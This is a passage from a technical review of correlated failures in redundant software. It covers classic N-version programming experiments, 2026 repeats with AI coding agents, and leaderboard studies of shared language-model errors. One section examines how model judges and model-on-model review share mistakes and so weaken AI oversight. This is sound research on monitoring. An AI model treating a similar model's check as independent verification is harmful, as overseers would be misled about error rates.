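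Van der Meulen measured how often two randomly chosen programs both fail, compared with how often one does. Among unreliable programs, failures were close to independent. As he removed the worst programs from the pool, the rest failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Adding a second program still cut the failure rate of reliable programs by a factor of about 100 on average. But if two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, the second should cut the failure rate by a factor of 10,000. A reduction of only 100 would mean 100 times as many joint failures as expected under independence.

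On one short arithmetic problem, programmers' 8,069 incorrect first attempts fell into 1,012 groups with different behaviour. Only a few of the groups were common, and a few mistakes largely determined which inputs were hard. Most of the shared failures came from a few common mistakes, so hundreds of distinct errors do not imply that two programs will rarely share one.

Choosing the two programs from different languages improved the pair only slightly, even though Pascal programmers made almost none of the loop errors that were common in C and C++. This agrees with the earlier fault analysis. Prokop, writing for NASA, quotes Brilliant and colleagues as saying that different programming languages would not greatly reduce the incidence of such faults.

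The contest data have weaknesses. The programs were short, and most of the programmers were probably students working without supervision. The contest website reported after each attempt whether the program was correct, which seldom happens in ordinary software development. But the entrants came from all over the world, so the results are harder to attribute to one university's teaching.

### Three ordinary versions or one good one

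In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that money is better spent on several versions of a program than on making one version excellent. As Littlewood and colleagues recount his argument, three versions of ordinary quality with a majority vote will outperform a single state-of-the-art version even though their failures are correlated, and the advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

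The missile data give Hatton some support. The average program failed on 698 inputs per million, and the average vote of three on 37, a nineteenfold improvement. But eight of the 27 programs individually failed fewer than 37 times, so one good program could beat the average vote. The comparison therefore depends on whether extra money and care can reliably produce a program as good as those eight, which the experiment did not test.

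Littlewood and colleagues questioned the claim that the advantage grows with reliability. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs from the missile data one at a time. They then looked at the NASA programs under six operating conditions, across which the average version's reliability varied. The table shows some of their results.

| Programs | One version: failures per million | Vote of three: failures per million | Improvement |
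|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Missile, without the 4 worst | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| Missile, without the 9 worst | 70 | 1.5 | 47 times |
| Missile, without the 15 worst | 17 | 0.2 | 92 times |
| NASA, condition with the fewest failures | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| NASA, an intermediate condition | 472 | 140 | 3 times |
| NASA, second-worst condition | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
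| NASA, worst condition | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

In the missile data, the benefit of voting mostly grew as the programs improved, as Hatton's argument requires, but in the NASA data voting helped least where the versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues accepted that neither experiment was designed to test how the benefit changes with reliability. The last missile figures are also based on very few joint failures. Still, the NASA results show that an organisation cannot assume Hatton's trend holds for its own systems without measuring how they fail.

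Bishop treats the choice between a single version and a vote of three as a gamble. If each version has a probability p of containing no faults, and all faulty versions are pessimistically assumed to share the same fault, the vote masks every failure with probability p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so the vote is no safer than a single version, and at lower values of p it is riskier. At p = 0.9 it is about 0.97, which cuts the risk to less than a third of a single version's. If the faults differ, the odds improve considerably, because the other versions can usually outvote a faulty one. Bishop concludes that diversity gives the most confidence when each version is already likely to be free of faults, so it cannot replace careful quality control.

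None of these experiments could show that redundancy is useless, and Knight and Leveson thought that more versions might still achieve the required reliability, provided that engineers used a model of coincident errors to predict it. But their data rule out predicting reliability by assuming that versions fail independently. For the missile programs, that assumption gives a vote among three versions an average failure rate of about one in a million, whereas the actual rate was more than 30 times higher.

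## The same experiments with AI programmers

N-version programming was always expensive mainly because several teams had to be paid to write the same program, and AI coding agents have removed most of that expense. A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it edit files, run programs and correct its own errors. In *Galápagos* (2024), Ron, Gaspar and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing C functions in different ways and used formal checks to confirm that each rewrite behaved like the original. Running the variants together guards against bugs in the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, but any mistake in the original remains in every variant. In two experiments from 2026, researchers instead gave models only a description of each task and tested whether the resulting programs failed on the same inputs.

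### The missile program again

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models from several developers, run in five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification, the 15 sample inputs with their answers, and the function for comparing real numbers, but no hint about which algorithms to use.

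Forty-eight of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, 12 did not produce the required file, five produced a program that crashed at once, and four gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a comparison of the two experiments, points out that agents that failed got no chance to fix their programs.

Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when only about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson used came to 29.2 here, far above the 2.6 needed to reject independence.

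The 429 joint failures are only 3.7 times the predicted number, but this ratio understates how alike the programs were. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures in the experiment. It failed so often that it accounts for about three-quarters of the joint failures that independence predicts. Without it, the prediction falls to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429. The ratio is also much higher within each language, at 17 for Python, 85 for Rust and 155 for Pascal.

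The published counts and pairwise correlations imply that sixteen programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. Two others, one of them the worst program, failed on those 419 and more. These 18 programs covered all three languages, with eight in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python. A separate pair of programs shared ten failures, which brings the total to 429.

Using different harnesses did not prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different harnesses, both programs failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on identical inputs. The choice of harness and model still made some difference, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the screening failed on any of the million inputs.

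### One mistake about circles

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three radar points can fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program has to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

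A triangle's circumcircle is also the smallest circle that contains it if no angle is above 90 degrees. If one angle is above 90 degrees, the smallest containing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit in a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0), but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the condition specifies a radius of 2.2, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that they do not.

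The mistake changes the result only when the specified radius is between the radii of the two circles and the error reaches one of the program's outputs. Both conditions held for about one input in 2,400, so a program with this fault had a 92% chance of passing 200 random acceptance tests.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak or ambiguous parts of the specification. This explanation fits one of the smaller faults, where the specification does not make clear whether a program should use the angle inside three points or the one outside. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they give different results in borderline cases when numbers are compared with limited precision. The circle condition, however, has only one correct reading as Ron and colleagues describe it, and the agents' programs got the geometry wrong. A clearer specification might not have prevented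 that mistake, which caused the 419 shared failures.

The students in 1986 also shared mistakes in geometry. Shortly before the new results appeared, Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, recalled the explanation that people taught in much the same way make the same errors, and suggested that language models might have a similar weakness. The circle mistake is consistent with that, although the experiment did not examine the models' training data. Because the programs contained the same error, Bishop's explanation for the students' results, the many conditions joined by "or", does not seem to be needed here.

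### What the vote gained

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs. The average trio failed on 131 inputs, while the average single program failed on 387. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice, even though the programs do not fail independently.

Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program. The other 47 programs average 173 failures each. Voting could not remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

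| | Single programs | Trios with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Share failing on the 419 shared inputs | 38% | 31% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

A program picked at random had a 38% chance of being one that failed on the 419 shared inputs. Picking three at random and taking a vote reduced that chance only to 31%. Bishop's formula gives nearly the same figure for the pessimistic case in which all faulty versions have the same fault. Voting mainly protected against the worst outcome, since no trio failed more than 419 times.

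If the 48 programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million. The actual rate was more than 400 times higher. For the student programs, the actual rate was just over 30 times higher than independence would predict. The agents wrote better programs on average, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate of their trios by a larger factor.

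Comparing the programs during development might have been more useful than voting on their outputs afterwards. On each of the 419 inputs, 18 programs were wrong and 30 were right, so an engineer could have used the disagreement to find the problem and correct the circle calculation in every version. Ron and colleagues propose a similar use of shared failures in future work, to find and clarify ambiguous parts of a specification.

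The experiment used one specification for a small program and produced only one version for each combination of harness, model and language, so a second run would give different counts. The specification is decades old, and some of the models may have seen it, or programs that implement it, in training. Shape of Code adds that the agents' low error rates do not show that they are better than professional programmers, because later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment.

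### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

Nogueira and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in July 2026. They started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that had proved too hard or too easy for earlier AI-written programs, those with short solutions, and six that allowed more than one right answer. This left 224. Twelve models wrote solutions to each in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. With five attempts at each combination of language and prompt, every model wrote 75 programs per problem.

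As in the missile experiments, a program counted only if it passed a short screening, here three basic tests. The remaining tests for each problem consisted of about ten ordinary inputs and 20 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. About 41% of the programs failed the screening, 19% passed it but failed at least one later test, and 40% passed every test.

To measure whether two programs shared failures, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed, O, with the number expected under independence. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the T tests, their statistic is:

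Z = (O − F₁F₂/T) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

The numerator is the number of shared failures above what independence predicts, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of shared failures when each program's failures are spread at random over the tests. Suppose one program fails four of ten tests and another fails three. If they failed independently, they would share 1.2 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. If the first program fails all three tests that the second fails, Z is 2.4. Because the formula uses each program's own failure count, two bad programs do not get a high Z merely because both fail often.

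On ordinary inputs, Z averaged 2.04 across all pairs of programs. In an average problem, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than they would if they failed independently, compared with about 5% expected by chance. On edge cases, average Z rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs to 71.8%.

Nogueira and colleagues take the rise to mean that failures are more closely aligned on difficult inputs. This is plausible, but the statistic also rises with the number of tests. Two programs that fail on exactly the same inputs score √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, which gives 3 for 10 tests and about 4.4 for 20. There were twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and that difference alone could account for much of the rise.

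The baseline also ignores that some tests are harder than others, which makes even independently written programs fail together. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary inputs from edge cases partly for this reason, but difficulty can still vary within each group. A high score therefore does not prove that one model influenced another or that both learned from the same examples. An organisation that relies on a second program to catch the first one's errors loses the same protection whatever the cause.

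### Which models failed differently

Changing the model reduced shared failures more than changing the programming language did, and changing the prompt had almost no effect. Even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution, programs failed on much the same inputs. Different models also wrote less similar code. In C++, a similarity index from 0 to 1 averaged 0.76 for two programs by the same model and 0.55 for programs by different models. But the differences were mostly in surface details, and programs that looked different still often failed on the same inputs.

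The effect of changing models depended heavily on which two were paired. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, with an average Z of 0.80 on ordinary inputs. The failures of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were among the most correlated, at 2.40, although the models come from companies in different countries. Buying from two developers would have given much less protection with the second pair than with the first.

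Stronger models generally failed in more distinctive ways, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found on test questions. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. In one problem, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they used a long loop instead of a short formula. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none. But a strong model's failures were still closely correlated across attempts, so running it several times added little diversity.

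Some failures that looked different had the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems. In one problem, programs had to determine whether matching values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs for this problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, without examining how the values were arranged.

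A vote can still work in such a case, but the overlap may not stay low if inputs that expose the common mistake in every program become more frequent.

### How much of the possible gain voting captured

Nogueira and colleagues measured the benefit of voting with what they call redundancy effectiveness. It is the improvement that a majority vote actually achieves, divided by the improvement it would achieve if the programs failed independently:

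effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

A program or a vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Suppose three programs are each reliable on 80% of problems, and a vote would reach 90% if their failures were independent. If the vote reaches only 84%, it gains four of the ten percentage points that independent failures would have given, so its effectiveness is 0.4.

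To estimate the result they would expect if the programs failed independently, the researchers took each program's failure rate on a problem and assumed that its failures were spread randomly across the tests. They calculated the chance that most of the programs would pass a given test, then multiplied those chances across all the tests.

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. The 0.88 is surprisingly high, because only about 68% of the programs that got through the screening passed every test. The researchers average their results by problem, which may explain some of the gap, but the absolute values deserve less weight than the comparisons between groups. The table shows these comparisons, with reliability first and effectiveness second in each cell.

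| Programs in the vote | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.91 / 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.94 / 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.90 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.90 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.90 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.44 |

Voting among programs from different models achieved less than half of the gain it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and using five programs instead of three did not raise that share. When all the programs came from a single model, the share was about a quarter. For each of the twelve models, the share was higher when its programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of its own.

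The table also seems to contradict this, because votes among programs from one model had the higher absolute reliability. Nogueira and colleagues attribute that higher reliability to the screening. Strong models get many more programs through, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of programs. If a strong model has 60 programs left for a problem and a weak model has 15, the strong model's programs can form 34,220 trios and the weak model's only 455. The average for single-model groups therefore mostly describes strong models, while mixed groups contain more programs by weak ones. The imbalance is even greater with groups of five, which would help explain why the single-model figure rises to 0.94.

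The higher figure thus mainly reflects which models are counted. It still matters to a buyer, because one good model can outperform a diverse group. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, and GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. No combination did better than the best single model. Some combinations of weak models did worse than their members. For example, five-way votes drawn from Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder had negative effectiveness.

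Contest problems are short, precisely worded and easy to mark, unlike most professional programming tasks. These were chosen because earlier models had found them neither very easy nor very hard. Two-thirds of the tests were edge cases, which are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so the results do not show how often such programs would fail in practice. The twelve models included some that were already old, such as Claude 3 Haiku, and none of the largest available. If stronger models do fail in more distinctive ways, the failures of a newer set might be less correlated.

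Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems favour independence because they leave no room for shared misreadings of a vague specification. Real projects add that source of shared error, but they might also give developers more freedom to design a system in different ways, so it is hard to say whether failures there would be more or less correlated.

### Choosing and reviewing instead of voting

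A majority vote discards correct programs that are in the minority. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) tested ten small open models from five families on writing programs and fixing bugs. On one set of tasks, the models together solved up to 83% more problems than the best one solved alone. Selecting the programs that most resembled the others often meant selecting a common mistake, a problem the researchers call the "popularity trap". Selecting a few varied programs instead captured up to 95% of what the models could achieve together. But those few still include wrong programs, so this method is useful mainly to someone with tests that can identify the right one.

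A second model can also review work instead of redoing it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, documentation and presentation scripts. The model that wrote the pieces, recorded as Claude Opus 4.6, found 42.7% of the errors when it reviewed each piece twice in fresh sessions. When another developer's model did one of the two reviews, the two models together found 56.7%.

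The second reviewer may have helped more because it was skilled than because it was a different model. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, scored no higher than reviews by the model that wrote the work. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the planted errors.

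## Test-question data: how often models give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to compare the mistakes of many models. Every model answers the same questions, and when two models both get a question wrong, the options they picked show whether they made the same mistake. Public leaderboards have stored these answers for hundreds of models.

### Two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues took their data from two leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which includes proprietary models, supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

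For each pair of models, the researchers measured error agreement, which is how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Two models that picked at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time on Helm and 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face questions. The actual averages were 60% and 42.3%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by picking at random.

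When two of Meta's Llama models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that linked the two. A customer who bought both would have been using practically the same model on these questions.

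However, even unrelated models would give the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because people who write tests include wrong options that look right. Researchers disagree about how much of the agreement this explains, as part of a separate dispute over the measures.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to its error agreement when its other characteristics stay the same. The table applies their estimates to several kinds of pair. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy on that leaderboard.

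| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 46% | 62% |
| Average accuracy, same base architecture | 47% | not available |
| Both strong, different companies | 45% | 74% |
| Both weak, different companies | 39% | 52% |
| One strong, one weak, different companies | 38% | 58% |

Choosing two models from different companies instead of the same one lowers their expected agreement on shared errors by only two percentage points on Helm and less than seven on Hugging Face. Accuracy has a much larger effect on Helm, where two strong models from different companies agree on 74% of their shared errors, compared with 62% for two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face the effect of accuracy is smaller, and two weak models agree about as often as two average ones.

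The very small reported standard errors probably overstate the precision of these estimates, because each of the 349 models appears in 348 pairs and so the 60,726 pairs are not independent. The characteristics in the regression explain 34% of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm.

### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to allow for this. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

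κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Negative values mean they agree less often than independent models would.

Observed agreement uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, because a model that gives an option 51% is much less committed than one that gives it 99%. For each question, the two models' probabilities for an option are multiplied together and added up over all the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the right option, and every question has k options, then:

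expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always assign all their probability to one option. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, of questions. If they are both wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6%, they agree on 76%, and κ is 0.31. If they were still both wrong on 10% but never gave the same wrong answer, κ would be 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, would give both cases the same score because it depends only on whether each model was right.

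Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same group. On two sets of difficult questions, more accurate models made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained the trend.

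### When one model checks another

Many organisations use one model as a judge to mark another's work. If the judge shares the other model's mistakes, it will mark them as correct. Suppose the judge gets 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong, the model it marks gets 40 wrong, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 55 |
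| Both wrong, same answer | 2.7 | 9 |
| Answers the judge accepts | 50.7 | 64 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 5% | 14% |

In the right-hand column, both models are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, which is the Helm average. The judge scores the model at 64% accuracy, but its true accuracy is 60%. More importantly, an accepted answer is almost three times as likely to be wrong as an auditor would expect if they assumed the two models' errors were independent.

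Kim and colleagues found this kind of distortion when they used leading models' answers in place of the answer key. Each model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company or family. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

Models that judge written answers also favour models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. After allowing for the models' accuracy, judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, although the relationship was weaker for the most capable judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions,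 by 51% to 41%.

The reliability of agreement between models depends heavily on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 answer the same questions separately. The four models agreed on 85% of 500 mathematics problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 14% of all questions.

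Attractive wrong options or faulty questions seem the best explanation for the MMLU-Pro result. Liu attributes it to the test's ten options, but more options make models less likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. The panel's majority answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, where guessing would score 25%. That is surprisingly low for these models, and the prompts or the grading may have lowered the score. The contrast between mathematics and the other subjects is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

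Asking the same model a question repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 participants in a university course had collected by asking models each question 50 times. In 77% of the GPQA cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller, exploratory comparison found that GPT-4.1 and two Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

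### Forecasts by three companies' models

Forecasting questions have no list of plausible wrong options, so they test whether models also share errors outside exam formats. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw a question's title and background and estimated the probability that the answer would be yes.

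Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 70% for an event that did not happen has an error of +0.7. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's errors had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74 with those of the other two models. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

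The models might have seen some outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three were correct and extremely confident. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise, and notes that correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. That conclusion goes too far because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both forecasters in a pair. This makes their errors correlated even if the forecasters have nothing in common. If two people each wrote down an unrelated random number between 0 and 100% for every question, and half the answers were yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

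The models did much better than random numbers, so this effect cannot account for the whole correlation. But zero is the wrong baseline, and the human range comes from earlier research, not these 568 questions. A fair comparison would calculate the same correlation for individual people on the same questions.

The Metaculus community's combined forecasts were more accurate than those of any of the three models. Their mean squared error was 0.084, about half that of Claude, the best model, at 0.161. The community could follow the news, which gave it an advantage. Still, for this kind of question, a crowd of experienced people was a much better check on one model than either of the other two models.

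Rough numerical estimates give better evidence of shared error on questions without fixed answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities of very different sizes. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, averaging 30 estimates improves accuracy only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. A strong correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for any shared tendency to underestimate very large quantities. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families.

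### Repeats with newer models

The leaderboard studies date from early 2025, and the models they tested are now old. In September 2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* reported on 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok. Each model answered questions from ten sets of tests, answering each question five times.

The study used a stricter baseline than random choice. For each pair, it measured how often the other 36 models gave matching wrong answers to each question, so a wrong answer that many models choose raises the agreement expected by chance. The pairs still agreed more than expected, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The excess was 0.17 among pairs whose open-ended writing had the most similar sequential patterns and 0.09 among those with the least similar. Comparing writing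 patterns may therefore help identify a promising partner for a model before testing for shared errors, but nobody has yet shown that partners chosen this way make a better combined system.

Liu's four models had an average error correlation of 0.47 across families. It was 0.52 for models of different sizes within the Qwen family and 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. As in the leaderboard data, changing developer reduced the correlation, but most of it remained.

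### Do stronger models fail more alike?

Both leaderboard studies found that stronger models make more similar mistakes, but Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Which finding applies matters to an organisation that upgrades both its main model and its backup.

Part of the conflict comes from what the studies count. Error agreement starts with questions that both models got wrong and asks whether their answers match. The coding study asked whether two programs failed the same tests, whatever output they produced. These measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions:

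| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by each model | 400 | 100 |
| Both wrong, if independent | 160 | 10 |
| Both wrong, observed | 280 | 12 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 112 | 8 |
| Error agreement | 40% | 67% |

The strong models fail almost independently, yet their error agreement is much higher. They are also the safer pair, because they give the same wrong answer 8 times instead of 112. A rise in error agreement alone therefore does not mean that a backup has become less useful.

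The studies also paired models differently. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues averaged each model's results over partners that were often much weaker, and their statistic tends to be low for such unequal pairs. Suppose a strong program fails one test out of ten, and a weak program fails that test and four others. The pair scores only 1, even though the weak program fails every test the strong one does. Two weak programs that fail the same five tests score 3.

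This is probably part of why strong coding models appear distinctive. In the least correlated pair, 80% of GPT-OSS's screened programs passed every test, compared with 45% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. When Nogueira and colleagues paired strong models, voting captured only a moderate share of the gain that independence would have allowed, which would be surprising if strong models failed in unrelated ways.

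The leaderboard data also suggest that two models of similar accuracy are more likely to give the same wrong answer, whether both are strong or both are weak. Kim and colleagues repeated their regression with agreement measured over all questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. On Hugging Face, strong pairs and weak pairs both agreed 26% of the time, and mixed pairs agreed less. On Helm, strong pairs still agreed more than weak pairs (32% versus 23%). This measure is also biased, because better models have fewer errors in common even when they fail independently.

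Fixed answer choices are another possible reason. A strong model can rule out the absurd options, leaving only the one or two most tempting mistakes, while a program can go wrong in many more ways. Wrong answers seem to match less often when models write their own. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal descriptions of what each program should do. Two wrong descriptions from the same model had the same meaning in about 25% of cases on one set of tasks and 10% on a harder set. Both rates are well below the leaderboard averages, even though the same model wrote both descriptions. But the numerical estimates show that errors can remain strongly correlated without answer choices, so fixed choices cannot be the whole explanation.

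Models can also give the same wrong answer because they favour the same letter when they guess. Ali (2026) tested this in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* by moving the answers to different letters. Among 24 models, letter preference was the largest shared pattern apart from general skill, but it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it seems unlikely to explain why the strongest models agree.

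Faulty questions could matter much more, because when the answer key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer are counted as making the same error. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions and models' real errors are independent and random. Two models that know 60% of the answers would then have an error agreement of about 36%. For two that know 90%, it would be about 73%, because faulty questions would make up most of the questions both are marked wrong on. Better models would therefore appear to make more similar errors even though their real errors were independent.

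Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. Liu found that unanimous wrong answers on GPQA often came from a convention that all the models applied, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Whether this is a real shared mistake depends on what the question asked for. The coding study was less exposed to such problems because Nogueira and colleagues removed tasks with more than one valid output and checked their tests against programs written by people. Goel and colleagues' finding that difficulty matters little does not rule out faulty keys, since easy questions can have them too. To settle the point, experts would need to recheck the questions that strong models jointly miss.

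The trend measured on the models of early 2025 may not hold for their successors. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick any word, and 27 of them answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Across 31 such prompts, later releases in the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok families mostly gave more conventional answers, but the latest flagship models partly reversed this shift. These answers are arbitrary choices rather than errors, so they are only indirect evidence.

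## The dispute over how to measure shared error

To say that two models share too many errors, researchers need to know how many errors independent models would share. They cannot observe this directly, so they compare real models with a null model, a statistical description of how independent models would behave. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues and found that the measured excess can almost disappear when the null model changes. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper, so he is partly questioning his own result.

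### What an accuracy-only baseline misses

The simplest null model uses only how often each model is right. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it predicts that they will be both right or both wrong on this share of questions:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The formula treats every question as equally hard. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right. On any given question, the two models' results are independent. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so the formula predicts a match on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of questions. But they match on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. The extra eight percentage points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

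If two models have the same difficulty function, their agreement exceeds an accuracy-only baseline by twice the variance of that function, the same variance that appears in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Such models therefore show excess agreement whenever some questions are harder than others.

Tempting wrong options cause a similar problem for the baselines used by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, which assume that models choose randomly among the wrong options. If one of three wrong options attracts 80% of the models that miss a question and the others attract 10% each, two independent models that both miss it will choose the same option 66% of the time, not 33%. If every question had a wrong option that tempting, that would be enough to produce the 60% average on Helm.

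### Item response theory

Item response theory is a method from educational and psychological testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Jo and colleagues used this version:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

- Yᵢⱼ is 1 if model j gets question i right and 0 if it gets it wrong.
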